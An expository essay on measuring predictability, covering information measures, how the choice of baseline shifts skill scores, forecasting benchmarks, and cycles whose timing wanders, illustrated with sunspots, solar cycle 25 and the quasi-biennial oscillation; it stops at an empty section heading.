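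Sienkiewicz (2017), in *Predictability and the decay of information in mathematical and physical systems*, shows how easily a bad model can be mistaken for an unpredictable system. In one experiment, Sienkiewicz ran the Hénon map, a chaotic rule that repeatedly transforms a pair of numbers, twice from exactly the same starting point but used more decimal places in one run. The results were far apart after somewhere between 32 and 40 steps. A forecaster who used the less precise run to predict the other would eventually fail even with a perfect initial measurement, and the failure would look much like the growth of a small measurement error.

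### Whether a gain in nats is worth anything

Few people who use forecasts care about logarithmic loss, but a gambler who bets repeatedly at fair odds and reinvests the winnings should. Mutual information is exactly the amount by which the best strategy raises the average growth rate of the gambler's wealth. After allowing for differences between people, Bartoš and colleagues estimate the chance of a same-side landing at 50.98%, which corresponds to 0.0002 nats of mutual information per toss. The best strategy is to stake about 2% of one's wealth on a same-side landing at each toss, which typically leaves the gambler about 21% richer after 1,000 tosses.

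For other users, a tiny number of nats can be worth a surprising amount of money. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that someone who knows the coin's starting side would earn an average of $19 from 1,000 one-dollar bets. On comparable bets, a casino earns $5 at six-deck blackjack against a perfect player and $27 at single-zero roulette. If the true chance is 50% plus a small amount d, the expected profit per dollar bet is 2d, while the mutual information is only about 2d² nats, so the information shrinks faster than the profit as d gets smaller.

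The mismatch is worse for rare disasters. Suppose a forecast raises the chance that a subway will flood tomorrow from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The relative entropy is only 0.0014 nats, but the risk is ten times higher, which may well justify closing the flood gates.

The reverse also happens. In the running example, October's temperature provides 0.144 nats of information about November's. This helps someone betting on whether November will be warmer or colder than usual, because November falls on the same side of the cycle as October two times out of three. But suppose a gardener will protect some plants only if the chance that November's average temperature is below freezing is more than 10%. The cycle's value for November is 5 degrees, so October would have to be more than 5.6 degrees below its own average to push the chance that high. This happens in about one year in 370. In all other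 years the gardener does the same thing with or without the forecast, so the information is almost useless to the gardener.

The source that provides more nats is also not the best for every user. Suppose a storm will hit one of four towns, each equally likely. One forecaster can say whether it will hit the northern pair or the southern pair, which provides 0.69 nats. Another can say only whether it will hit the port, which provides 0.56 nats. The second forecaster is more useful to the mayor of the port. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) describes a stricter condition, introduced by the statistician David Blackwell, that makes one source at least as good as another for every decision. The condition is that adding noise to the stronger source can reproduce the weaker one. Neither storm forecast can be reproduced from the other in this way.

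The objection is right that nats don't measure usefulness in general. But if the mutual information is zero, the observations can't improve any decision, because they never change the probabilities on which the decision depends. If it is small, Pinsker's inequality limits how much they can change those probabilities. On average, the chance of any event changes by at most the square root of half the mutual information. In the running example, that is about 6 percentage points at a horizon of three months.

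Whether 6 points matter depends on what is at stake. Catt says that when forecastability is near zero, no method can materially improve on the baseline under any loss, but the coin bets and the flood gates show that this claim depends heavily on what counts as "materially". In *On the Limits of Prediction*, Catt (2026) is more careful and lets the user choose the smallest gain worth having, based on the resources modelling takes and the harm errors do. The running example's temperature is predictable one month ahead with a cutoff of 0.1 nats and two months ahead with a cutoff of 0.01 nats.

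## Whether a regular cycle counts as predictable

Whether the yearly cycle in the running example counts as predictable depends on which of the two senses described so far is used. The cycle is predictable if the word means accuracy, but it adds nothing to predictability if the word means dependence on what the forecaster has observed.

The argument for calling the cycle predictable is that a quantity is predictable if people can forecast it accurately, and the calendar forecast stays accurate as long as the cycle keeps its shape and period. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, likewise calls the daily and yearly variations of the weather "highly predictable by pure extrapolation". Shu and Lampos (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Predictability Quantification of Multivariable Time Series*, test their predictability score on invented series and expect it to be 1 whenever a series contains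 no noise.

The opposing argument starts from the narrower premise that a quantity is predictable only if observations change the forecast. We can forecast January's average temperature from the calendar alone. Thermometer readings don't change that forecast, so the forecaster gets no credit for forecasting the cycle.

This argument is valid too, but it depends on what counts as an observation. The forecaster uses no recent weather data but does rely on monthly averages, which usually come from decades of thermometer readings. The argument also assumes that the forecaster knows the date. If a forecaster doesn't know the date but knows the long-run average and how strongly temperatures a given number of months apart are correlated, one reading explains about 70% of the variance one month ahead. It explains about 86% six months ahead, because a hot month now means a cold one half a year later.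 For a forecaster who knows the date, the same reading lowers the mean squared error one month ahead from 4 to 3 and is practically useless at six months.

So the two sides may agree about the temperature and disagree only about whether to credit a forecast for knowing the date and the usual cycle or to treat these as common knowledge. When a forecast is scored, the choice of baseline determines whether it gets that credit.

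### How the baseline changes the score

*Forecast Verification*, a guide from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, defines *accuracy* as the agreement between forecast and outcome, and *skill* as accuracy relative to a baseline. By these definitions, the calendar forecast is accurate but has no skill relative to the monthly averages.

In the running example, the best possible forecast combines the calendar with the latest temperature. Its mean squared error is 3 one month ahead and just under 4 six months ahead. Each row of the table gives this same forecast's score against a different baseline.

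| Baseline | Explained share, 1 month ahead | Explained share, 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| Latest value | 82.8% | 98.1% |
| Same month last year | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Average for the month | 25.0% | 0.02% |

The forecast looks excellent at both horizons when compared with the overall average, but compared with the monthly average it shows modest skill at one month and no skill at six. In the second row, where the baseline copies the latest value, the score rises with the longer horizon even though the forecast gets slightly worse. This happens because copying the latest value works tolerably for next month but very badly for six months ahead, when it predicts July's heat for January.

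*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines a skill score as the gain in accuracy over a baseline, as a proportion of the total possible gain. A flat baseline makes the total possible gain large, so good and mediocre forecasters get similar scores. For example, using the latest temperature reduces the squared error by one unit. With the overall average as the baseline, the total possible gain is 54 units, so that improvement raises the score only from 92.6% to 94.4%. With the monthly average, the total possible gain is 4 units, and the score rises from zero to 25%.

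Measured against the flat baseline, a forecast also scores higher where the seasons are stronger. If the cycle swung 20 degrees either side of its midpoint instead of 10, the explained share one month ahead would be 98.5%, with the same errors.

The choice of baseline can be implicit in a formula. To check their score, Shu and Lampos define a reference value for predictability as one minus the fraction of the total variance that remains once the past is known. If the total variance is measured around the overall average, a noise-free cycle gets a 1, as they intend. If it is measured around the average for each calendar month, a noise-free cycle has no variance, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which makes the value undefined rather than low.

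### The seasons and climate change

If the seasons don't count as predictable because the climatological distribution for each date already includes them, then a correct forecast of global warming shows no predictability either, which is a strange conclusion about such an important forecast. The seasons come from changes in sunlight over the year, which make summer warmer than winter. Greenhouse gases also affect the climate from outside, so the climatological distribution for a date in 2060 should include their effect too, and a correct forecast of warming would match it.

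Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. Prediction of the *first kind* follows events in chronological order to determine how the statistics of the weather will change, for example whether the next century will be colder than this one. Prediction of the *second kind* is about how the climate would respond to a given change, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. The predicted response to a doubling is a forecast of what will happen only if we also predict that carbon dioxide will double.

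Climate scientists have since turned this into two measurable quantities, although the match with Lorenz's categories is loose. *Initial-value predictability* is what recent observations add to the climatological distribution for the date being forecast. *Forced predictability* is the change in the climatological distribution itself between the date of the forecast and the date being forecast. Their sum is *total climate predictability*, which compares the full forecast with the assumption that today's climatological distribution will still apply:

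total = forced + initial-value

The sum is exact. Write p(y | o) for the forecast distribution, p₁(y) for the climatological distribution at the later date and p₀(y) for the one today. Then

ln [ p(y | o) / p₀(y) ] = ln [ p₁(y) / p₀(y) ] + ln [ p(y | o) / p₁(y) ]

Averaging over all observations and outcomes turns the last term into mutual information, the measure of dependence used earlier, and the term before it into the relative entropy between the two climatological distributions. If both are normal with the same variance, that relative entropy is

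forced = (change in the average)² / (2 × variance)

One month after July, the warmest month in the running example, the average has fallen by 1.34 degrees, so forced predictability is 1.34² / 8, or 0.22 nats. Initial-value predictability is 0.14, for a total of 0.37. Six months ahead, the average has fallen by 20 degrees, so forced predictability is 400 / 8, or 50 nats, and initial-value predictability is about 0.0001.

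The 50 nats mostly reflect how bad the baseline is, since it predicts in July that January will be just as hot. A more sensible baseline would use the same bell curve for every month, based on the year-round average and spread. A forecast based on the calendar would beat that baseline by 1.3 nats on average.

The measure also gives odd results for other dates. The average is 10 degrees in both October and April, so a forecast made in October for the following April has no forced predictability. Neither does a forecast from one July to the next. Yet a forecast based on the calendar is as accurate for these dates as it is from July to January. Forced predictability therefore measures how much the climate differs between two dates, and isn't a general measure of how well someone can predict a cycle.

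The comparison with today makes more sense for climate change, because people who build bridges or plant orchards often do assume that the climate will stay as it is. Suppose the running example also warmed by 1 degree over thirty years. From one July to the July thirty years later, forced predictability would be 1/8, or 0.125 nats, while initial-value predictability would be practically zero. By this measure, the warming adds about as much predictability as last month's temperature adds to next month's forecast, and 1/400 as much as the difference between July and January.

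Lorenz's condition about carbon dioxide still matters here because a forecast of warming can only be as accurate as the emissions it assumes. A forecast of the seasons needs no such assumption, since the Earth's tilt and orbit, which drive them, are predictable for a very long time. Emissions and volcanic eruptions are not, yet scientists also use the term "forced predictability" for their effects.

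In practice, forecasters avoid part of the problem by using averages of the past as the standard of comparison. This is often the 30-year average, according to the US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation*. Such an average includes the seasons but lags behind a warming climate. With 1 degree of steady warming in thirty years, it would be half a degree too cold, and a forecaster who only allowed for the trend would have an explained share of about 6%. Seasonal temperature forecasts do gain some of their measured skill from warming, though whether forecasters deserve credit for it is debatable.

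A baseline can also cover too long a period. Lorenz points out that if the standard is an average over many thousands of years, a forecast that the next ice age will not have begun a century from now counts as excellent. By that standard even next year's weather is predictable, since today's climate occupies only a small part of the range of climates in the baseline.

One remedy is to use an older forecast as the baseline. A forecast made from thirty-year-old observations already includes conditions that change over many centuries, so a newer forecast gets credit only for predicting faster changes. In the middle of a drought that lasts decades, a forecast made from last year's observations already includes the drought, so comparing today's forecast with it shows how much can be predicted about the weather within the drought. Comparing today's forecast with a much older one also gives credit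 for predicting that the drought will continue. The gap between the two forecasts is a choice, like a tolerance, and readers need to know it to interpret the result.

### When pooling creates skill

Forecasters can also choose a flat baseline unintentionally, by combining results from places or seasons with different averages. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrate this with an imaginary two-island planet where weather forecasting is impossible. Daily temperatures vary randomly around an average of +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. Each day's forecast is a set of 100 random draws from the island's own distribution, unrelated to the actual weather. These draws are used to forecast whether the temperature will be above zero.

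Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days for each value of α and scored the forecasts with three common measures. One was the *Brier skill score*, which is the explained share when the forecasts are probabilities and the outcomes are coded as 1 or 0. This score should always be zero, since the forecasts contain no information beyond each island's climate. But when Hamill and Juras pooled the islands, all three scores rose as α increased.

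Suppose a forecaster just states each island's long-run frequency of days above zero. With α = 1, this is 84% on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, and the mean squared error of these probabilities is 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.13. A constant forecast of the pooled frequency, 50%, has an error of 0.25, so the skill score relative to that baseline is about 0.47. With α = 2, it is 0.91.

Hamill and Juras add that the same can happen when forecasters pool seasons or times of day. January and July in the running example are an extreme version of the two islands, with averages five standard deviations on either side of 10 degrees. Someone who pooled the two months and asked whether each would be warmer than 10 degrees would give the calendar forecast a score of almost exactly 1, but scoring the same forecast within each month would give it zero.

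The pooled skill is real for some users. A traveller who knew the planet's overall climate but not how the islands differ would gain a lot from these forecasts. But the score is not evidence that someone can forecast the *weather*. The score also makes real progress hard to see, because when α is large, even worthless weather forecasts score close to 1 and a better model can score only slightly higher.

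Pooling also distorts scores by giving more weight to places where the event is common. In a further experiment, the forecasts were worthless on one island and good on the other, where their correlation with the outcome was 0.9. The event was a temperature above 2, and the measure was the *equitable threat score*, which rewards correct forecasts of an event beyond those expected by chance. When the event was about equally rare on both islands, the scores were about 0 and 0.42, and the pooled score was 0.19, close to the middle. Hamill and Juras then tripled the spread of temperatures on the island with good forecasts, so that the event happened there on 26% of days. That island's score rose to 0.53 and the pooled score to 0.50. The island with worthless forecasts now had little effect on the pooled score, because more than 98% of the correct forecasts of the event came from the other island.

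The effect is large in real data. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts, made one to two days ahead, of more than 5 mm of rain in 24 hours in the mainland United States, using the Januaries and Februaries of 25 years. Pooling the whole country gave an equitable threat score of about 0.415, although most locations scored far lower. They also sorted locations into six groups by how often such rain falls and scored each group separately. The average of those scores was about 0.28.

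Hamill and Juras recommend this kind of separate scoring, or choosing an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. But small groups give erratic scores, and users may not care about an event defined by the local median. Forecasters also need a reliable average for each place and season to use as a baseline. If they calculate it from the same few months they use for scoring, it fits those months too well and makes the forecast look worse than it is. Hamill and Juras also suggest scoring the climatological forecast first to check that it gets zero.

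### Seasonal naive forecasts and scaled errors

Many series are too short for reliable monthly averages or have a pattern that slowly changes. For these, forecasters often use a *seasonal naive* forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. For example, the forecast for next January is last January's temperature. The plain *naive* forecast, like persistence, repeats the latest value.

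Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, build a naive forecast into the unit of measurement. They wanted a measure that works across series in different units, and found that common choices fail on ordinary data. Percentage errors, for example, require dividing by the actual value, which is impossible for a month in which a company sells nothing. Their alternative, the *mean absolute scaled error*, divides the average size of the forecast's errors by the average size of the naive forecast's one-step errors in the past record:

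scaled error = average of |outcome − forecast| / average of |x(t) − x(t−m)|

m is 1 in the original version and the length of the cycle in the seasonal version, so monthly data with a yearly pattern has a seasonal m of 12.

In the running example, temperatures differ by about 3.55 degrees from one month to the next and by 2.26 degrees from the same month a year earlier. The best one-month-ahead forecast has an average error of 1.38 degrees, so its scaled error is 0.39 in the original version and 0.61 in the seasonal one. The seasonal version is stricter because the seasonal naive forecast already includes the cycle.

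A forecast with a scaled error above 1 can still be better than the naive forecast at the same horizon, because the original version of the measure always divides by the naive forecast's errors one step ahead, even when the forecast being scored is for a much later date. At six months in the running example, the naive forecast itself has a scaled error of about 3.6, so a forecast that scores 2 is much better. The documentation of the forecasting software mlr3forecast describes a value below 1 as better than the naive baseline, and readers may wrongly infer that any value above 1 is worse.

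A forecast based only on the calendar can still beat the seasonal naive baseline. The seasonal naive forecast repeats last January's temperature, including its noise, so its error combines the noise of two years. The calendar forecast averages many Januaries, which removes most of the old noise. It therefore has a scaled error of 0.71, or 1/√2, even though it uses no recent observations. A forecaster could report a 29% improvement over the seasonal naive forecast without being able to predict whether the coming January will be unusual.

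Current benchmarks for forecasting software use this baseline. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) collected 100 tasks on subjects including electricity, shop sales and hospital admissions. To score a model, they divide its error on each task by that of the seasonal naive forecast, take the geometric mean of these ratios and subtract it from 1. The best model, Chronos-2, a neural network trained in advance on many series, had a skill score of 35.5% for single-number forecasts. The plain naive forecast scored −16.7%. Chronos-2 would have scored about 45% if the baseline had been the plain naive forecast.

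The benchmark has no baseline made of monthly or hourly averages, so it is unclear how much of the 35.5% comes from averaging out old noise. The 29% from the running example is probably too high for real series, because their levels and patterns drift. A combination of conventional statistical methods, which can also average over several cycles, scored 16.4%.

Newer models have since scored higher. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists TimesFM-3, two variants of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 as the top five of 29 methods in September 2026, and *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) reports still higher scores for ci-proto XL in November. All these scores are relative to the seasonal naive baseline, so they measure improvement over copying the last cycle.

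The choice of baseline may not affect how models rank. In *fev-bench*, results are geometric means of error ratios, so changing the baseline multiplies every model's result by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged, except when ratios are extreme enough for the benchmark to cap them. With an ordinary average of ratios, the ranking can change. Suppose model A has errors of 1 and 4 on two tasks, and model B has errors of 2 on both. If the baseline's errors are 1 and 4, the average ratio is 1 for A and 1.25 for B, so A wins. If they are 4 and 1, the averages are about 2.1 and 1.25, so B wins. Under the geometric mean, the models tie in both cases. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests forecasts that depend on planned actions or other outside information. Every model scored much lower against a linear regression that used this information than against a baseline that repeated the last value,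 but the models' order stayed the same.

Whether a quantity seems predictable depends heavily on the baseline, and a seasonal baseline can be too easy to beat when there is no season. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) compares forecasts of share returns with a weekly seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the return from a week earlier. The best model for Google's shares had only 53% of the baseline's error, and the best for Apple's had 63%. But repeating an old return adds its noise to the forecast. If returns were normally distributed white noise, always forecasting zero would reduce the error to 71% of the baseline's, for the same reason that the calendar forecast does in the running example. When the study used zero as the baseline forecast, only 16 combinations of pretrained model and share showed any skill, mostly for Amazon and Google.

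## Noise in a cycle's values and noise in its timing

The calendar forecast in the running example is as accurate ten years ahead as one month ahead, because the yearly cycle always repeats on schedule. Other cycles run early or late. In 1927 the statistician Udny Yule used a pendulum to illustrate the difference between noise in a cycle's values and noise in its timing, and *No evidence for synchronization of the solar cycle by a "clock"* (Weisshaar, Cameron and Schüssler, 2023) applies his example to the Sun. If an observer misreads the pendulum's position, the readings are wrong but the swing is unaffected. If someone pelts the pendulum with peas, each hit makes it run slightly earlier or later than before, and nothing afterwards corrects the shift.

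Noise in a cycle's values and noise in its timing can look the same over a short record. Weisshaar and colleagues simulated both for an 11-year cycle, using timing errors with a standard deviation of 2 years. The two were virtually indistinguishable after 10 cycles. Some differences were visible after 84 cycles, and they were obvious after 1,024. Forecasters would like to tell the two apart much sooner, because only a cycle whose noise is confined to its values can be predicted centuries ahead.

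### A cycle that keeps time

Suppose a series is a cosine of amplitude A plus noise of variance s². The cosine has variance A²/2. A forecaster who knows its frequency and phase is wrong only by the noise, so the mean squared error is s² at every horizon. Measured against the long-run average, the result is

explained share = (A²/2) / (A²/2 + s²)

The formula does not depend on how far ahead the prediction is, so the running example's 92.6% applies both to next month and to the same month a century later.

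This assumes that the forecaster knows the frequency exactly. If the estimate is wrong by a small amount d, the forecast drifts out of step with the cycle, and after a time h the phase error is 2πdh. A phase error of ε adds A²(1 − cos ε) to the mean squared error from noise. Once ε passes 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle, the forecast is worse than the long-run average. For example, if someone believed that the year had 360 days, their forecasts would shift by about five more days each year. After twelve years, their temperature forecasts would be worse than always forecasting the average of 10 degrees, and after 35 years they would forecast summer temperatures in winter.

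Longer records reduce this error quickly. Weisshaar and colleagues give a formula for estimating the period by fitting a straight line to the dates of successive peaks. If the cycle keeps time and each date is off by an independent error with standard deviation T, the standard error of the period estimated from N cycles is

T √(12 / (N(N+1)(N+2)))

For long records this error is inversely proportional to N to the power 3/2, so doubling the record makes the estimate about 2.8 times as accurate. A factor of 2 comes from the longer span, because the same error in a date matters less when it is spread over more cycles. The rest comes from averaging over more peaks. If T is 2 years, ten cycles give the period to within 0.19 years and twenty give it to within 0.07. Predictions of the clock's timing ten cycles after the record ends are off by about 2.9 years with ten cycles of data, 1.5 years with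 twenty and 0.9 years with forty. Tide tables mostly avoid having to estimate periods from the record, because astronomy supplies the speed of each wave.

### A cycle whose timing wanders

Now suppose that the phase itself takes a random walk. On average it advances by one full turn, or 2π radians, per cycle. It also picks up a random shift with mean zero and variance q in each cycle, independent of earlier shifts. After h cycles the total shift W has variance qh. If the phase today is θ, the future value of the cycle is

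A cos(θ + 2πh + W) = A cos(θ + 2πh) cos W − A sin(θ + 2πh) sin W

The best forecast is the average of this over all possible shifts. The average of sin W is zero, since W is as likely to be positive as negative. If W is normally distributed, the average of cos W is exp(−qh/2). The best forecast is therefore

A exp(−qh/2) cos(θ + 2πh)

which is the old cycle with a smaller swing. Its variance is exp(−qh) times A²/2. For a best forecast, the variance of the forecast and the mean squared error add up to the total variance, so

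explained share = exp(−qh)

A cycle that runs 10% too long leaves the phase a tenth of a turn, or 0.63 radians, behind. If the standard deviation of cycle lengths is 10% of their average, q is about 0.63², or 0.39. The table also covers steadier and less steady cycles.

| Spread of cycle lengths | After 1 cycle | After 3 cycles | After 5 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 74% | 61% |
| 10% | 67% | 31% | 14% |
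| 20% | 21% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

These figures assume that the forecaster knows today's phase exactly and that the values contain no other noise. If the values do contain other noise, the share must be multiplied by the cycle's share of the variance. In the running example, where the cycle's share is 92.6%, a spread of 10% would leave 62% after one cycle.

If a forecaster keeps drawing the cycle at full size instead of shrinking its swing, the explained share is 2 exp(−qh/2) − 1. With a 10% spread, this is 64% after one cycle, 11% after three and −25% after five. The full-size curve looks more like the phenomenon, but from about three and a half cycles ahead it is a worse forecast than a flat line.

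A longer record helps much less when a cycle's timing is noisy than when it is regular. The error in the average period falls only as 1/√N, so doubling the record makes the estimate 1.4 times as accurate. Even knowing the average period exactly would not remove the decay in the table, because the decay comes from timing shifts that haven't happened yet.

Wandering timing also changes the earlier argument about whether a cycle deserves credit as predictable. No calendar can list the peaks of such a cycle, so the forecaster has to find the present phase from recent observations, which then improve the forecast for a few cycles. The cycle is predictable in the sense that the forecast depends on what the forecaster has observed. A perfectly timed cycle with a known phase is not predictable in this sense, because further observations would not improve the forecast.

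### Lines and bands in the spectrum

The two cycles also have different spectra. For a perfectly timed cosine, values a whole number of cycles apart are equal, however many cycles separate them. All its variance is therefore at one frequency, which appears in the spectrum as an infinitely narrow line. If the phase wanders, the autocorrelation at a lag of h cycles is

exp(−qh/2) cos(2πh)

so distant cycles gradually lose their relationship. The spectrum is the Fourier transform of the autocovariance, and the transform of a decaying cosine is a rounded peak. A single sine wave can stay in step with the series for a while, but neighbouring frequencies are needed to represent the drift.

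The peak's width at half its height is q/2π times its central frequency. With a 10% spread in cycle lengths, the width is about 6% of the central frequency. For an 11-year cycle, the half-height points are then at periods of about 10.7 and 11.4 years. The distinction between lines and continuous spectra also matters in theorems about the best possible forecast.

A record of N cycles blurs even a perfect line to a width of roughly 1/N of its frequency, so a short record hides the difference. With ten cycles the blur is 10%, which is wider than the peak itself, and the peak's true width begins to show only when the record is longer than about 16 cycles. The physicist Arthur Schuster's 1898 paper *On the investigation of hidden periodicities* compared this to the resolving power of a spectroscope. Separating two periods near 26 days as finely as opticians separate the two yellow lines of sodium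 would take at least 70 years of observations.

Schuster also proposed testing a suspected period by multiplying the series by a sine and a cosine of that period and adding up the products. If the period is real, the size of the total grows in proportion to the length of the record, but for irregular fluctuations it grows only as the square root of the length. A cycle whose timing wanders passes this test at first but fails once the series has drifted out of step with the trial wave. Schuster expected a line for the tides and a "band" near eleven years for sunspots.

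### The sunspot cycle and its supposed clock

Sunspots are dark patches on the Sun where the magnetic field is strong. Their number rises and falls about every eleven years. Telescope observations cover only a few dozen cycles, so researchers extend the record with tree rings. The Sun's magnetic field deflects some of the cosmic rays that produce radiocarbon in the atmosphere, so wood grown in a year of high solar activity tends to contain less radiocarbon.

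*Cyclic sunspot activity during the first millennium CE as reconstructed from radiocarbon* (Usoskin, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) identifies 91 cycles between the years 1 and 969, with an average length of 10.6 years. The cycles last from 7 to 16 years, but the 26 best-defined ones all last between 9 and 13. A range of four years among 26 cycles suggests a standard deviation of about one year, close to the 10% row of the table. The 84 later cycles that Weisshaar and colleagues analysed have a standard deviation of 2.2 years, or 20%, though errors in dating the cycles probably account for some of that. A forecaster could explain about two thirds of the cycle's variance one cycle ahead if the true figure is near 10%, but only a fifth if it is near 20%.

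That calculation assumes that timing errors accumulate. In 1978 the physicist Robert Dicke suggested that they might not. According to Nataf (2022), in *Tidally synchronized solar dynamo*, Dicke had noticed that three very short cycles from 1755 were followed by a very long one, as if an internal clock were correcting the Sun's timing. With a clock, a late peak makes one cycle longer and the next one shorter. If the timing errors are independent, the correlation between successive cycle lengths is −0.5, compared with zero in a random walk.

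Dicke used a ratio to distinguish a clock from a random walk. The numerator is the mean square of the timing errors, which are the gaps between the actual dates and an evenly spaced schedule fitted to them. The denominator is the mean square of the change in that error from one cycle to the next. For a clock with independent errors, each change combines two errors, so the ratio approaches 1/2 as the number of dates, N, increases. In a random walk, the errors build up while the changes stay the same size, so the ratio grows as N/15. With ten dates, the expected ratios are 0.40 for the clock and 0.65 for the random walk, which are hard to tell apart. With 84 dates, they are 0.49 and 5.6.

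Dicke had about 25 cycles, too few to decide the matter. Weisshaar and colleagues used a closely related ratio and rejected a clock at the 95% level with 28 telescopic cycles from 1712 to 2019, and at the 99% level with 84 radiocarbon cycles from 976 to 1888. Both records are consistent with a random walk. They also fitted a formula that allows for both kinds of timing noise at once, first used in 1929 for stars that vary in brightness. They estimated the accumulating errors at 1.9 years per cycle and the non-accumulating ones at practically zero. The second estimate is surprisingly low, since mistakes in dating individual cycles should look like non-accumulating noise.

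Stefani, Beer and Weier reply in *No evidence for absence of solar dynamo synchronization* (2023) that the radiocarbon result depends on a couple of doubtful cycles. The reconstruction has two minima around 1840, where astronomers observed only one, and an extra minimum around 1650, when sunspots were so rare that cycles are hard to identify. Without the extra minimum at each date, Dicke's ratio falls close to the value for a clock. Removing the one around 1650 accounts for most of the change. Even if that minimum was real, a clock could have slipped by one whole cycle, and the later minima would still fall on its schedule.

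The sensitivity is a serious weakness in the radiocarbon evidence. *Solar cyclic activity over the last millennium reconstructed from annual 14C data* (2021), which supplied the cycles, warns that individual ones can hardly be resolved during long periods of low activity. But the objection doesn't explain the telescopic result, because the telescopic record starts after 1650 and has only one minimum around 1840. Stefani and colleagues also compare the radiocarbon dates with an older list by Derek Schove, who worked mainly from reports of aurorae and assumed nine cycles per century. Weisshaar and colleagues reject the list because this assumption builds in a clock. Stefani and colleagues answer that the assumption would do no harm if the Sun does have a clock. That is true, but a list built on that assumption is poor evidence that the Sun has one.

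The proposed clock is the combined tide of Venus, Earth and Jupiter, with a period of 11.07 years. Critics point out that the tide raised inside the Sun is less than a millimetre high. Stefani, Horstmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adding further pieces to the synchronization puzzle*, argue that waves in the Sun could amplify it. They consider the planetary theory to be on "rather solid ground" but don't claim unassailable evidence for a clock. A clock with that period would fit 87 or 88 cycles into 969 years, but Usoskin and colleagues count 91 in the newer radiocarbon record. They class 41 of those as poorly defined or guesses, so three or four could be mistakes, and they still call the question open.

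On balance the evidence favours a random walk, mainly because of the telescopic cycles, whose dates both sides accept.

 

The choice between a clock and a random walk matters most for distant forecasts. If timing errors are 2 years, the expected error for a peak nine cycles ahead is about 2 years with a clock and about 6 years, more than half a cycle, with a random walk. *On the weak synchronization of a nonlinear solar dynamo oscillator* (2025) argues for a weak planetary influence and predicts, as a test, that the gap between the solar cycle and the planets' schedule will stay bounded in future cycles. The test will be slow because each cycle lasts about eleven years.

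### The forecast for solar cycle 25

A clock model and a random-walk model give similar forecasts for the next peak, and the peak's height can be harder to forecast than its date. In December 2019 an international panel issued the official forecast for solar cycle 25, the 25th counted from 1755. NOAA's *Solar Cycle 25 Forecast Update* (2019) gives the panel's dates and its forecast of the smoothed sunspot number, an average over about a year. The outcomes are from NOAA's *Solar prediction scientists announce Solar Cycle 25* (2021) and the Belgian solar data centre SIDC.

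| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum before the cycle | April 2020, ± 6 months | December 2019 |
| Date of the peak | July 2025, ± 8 months | October 2024 |
| Height of the peak | 115 | 160.9 |

The peak came nine months earlier than predicted, just outside the stated range. Four of those months came from the early minimum and five from a faster rise. Nine months is 7% of an eleven-year cycle, or about 25 degrees of phase. If the cycle were a plain cosine and timing were the only error, the prediction would still have explained 82% of the variance.

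The forecast of the height failed more clearly. The peak was 40% higher than forecast, and SIDC's *Solar Cycle 25 reached its maximum in October 2024* gives the panel's range as only 105 to 125. The panel had expected cycle 25 to resemble cycle 24, so its height forecast was close to plain persistence. The errors in height and timing may be related. Under Waldmeier's empirical rule, stronger cycles tend to rise faster, so a forecaster who underestimates a cycle's strength will tend to put its peak too late. Noise in a cycle's values and noise in its timing may therefore not be independent, although the simple models assume they are.

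In October 2023, NOAA (2023) revised the forecast to a peak of 137 to 173 between January and October 2024. The outcome fell within both ranges, though only just within the range of dates. The revised forecast was more accurate because the cycle was by then almost four years old and forecasters could see how fast it was rising, but most of the original lead time was gone.

### The quasi-biennial oscillation

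High above the equator, winds blow eastward for about a year and then westward for about a year. The full cycle, called the *quasi-biennial oscillation*, takes 28 months on average and is not tied to the calendar. Waves rising from the lower atmosphere drive it. Each new wind direction appears high in the stratosphere and descends about a kilometre a month. Renaud, Nadeau and Venaille (2019), in *Periodicity disruption of a model quasi-biennial oscillation*, call it the clearest example of a spontaneous periodic phenomenon in the atmosphere or oceans.

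Osprey, Butchart and colleagues (2016), in *An unexpected disruption of the atmospheric quasi-biennial oscillation*, counted 27 cycles in six decades of balloon measurements. The period ranged from 22 to 36 months, and forecasts had skill a few years ahead, roughly as far as a random walk in phase would allow. The cycle lengths have a standard deviation of 3 to 4 months, about 12.5% of the average, which gives an explained share of 54% after one cycle and 29% after two.

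The record's apparent steadiness from 1976 to 2014 is no evidence that anything was correcting the timing. The phase typically stayed within about 45 degrees of where a constant rate would have put it, but the 12.5% spread in cycle lengths is also 45 degrees, so Dicke's ratio is about 1. For the 17 cycles in that period, the expected ratio is 0.44 with a clock and 1.12 in a random walk. The calculation is rough, but the result is closer to a random walk.

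In February 2016 a layer of westward wind appeared in the middle of the eastward phase, about 22 km up. Osprey and colleagues compared each of 724 monthly wind profiles with its closest match from another time. The difference was typically 2 to 3 metres per second and at most 4.8 before 2016, but in March 2016 it was 10.1. A forecast started in December 2015 showed the eastward winds continuing as usual, and forecasters missed the disruption even one month ahead. Its main cause was waves from the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics, where the atmosphere is harder to predict.

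The oscillation resumed about 135 degrees behind its earlier schedule. A forecast that continued the old cycle at full size would now have had a mean squared error 3.4 times that of a forecast of the long-run average. Osprey and colleagues expected regular cycles from 2017, but in the winter of 2019–20 a second disruption, this time with waves from the Southern Hemisphere, moved the phase forward by about 135 degrees. By coincidence, this brought the oscillation close to its pre-2016 schedule.

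Such jumps should be very rare in a random walk with normally distributed steps. A shift of 135 degrees is three times the standard deviation for one cycle, so a shift at least that large should happen about once in 370 cycles, or more than 800 years, but two happened within four years. The decay formula described the ordinary drift reasonably well but was not useful for the disruptions.

### What a long regular record supports

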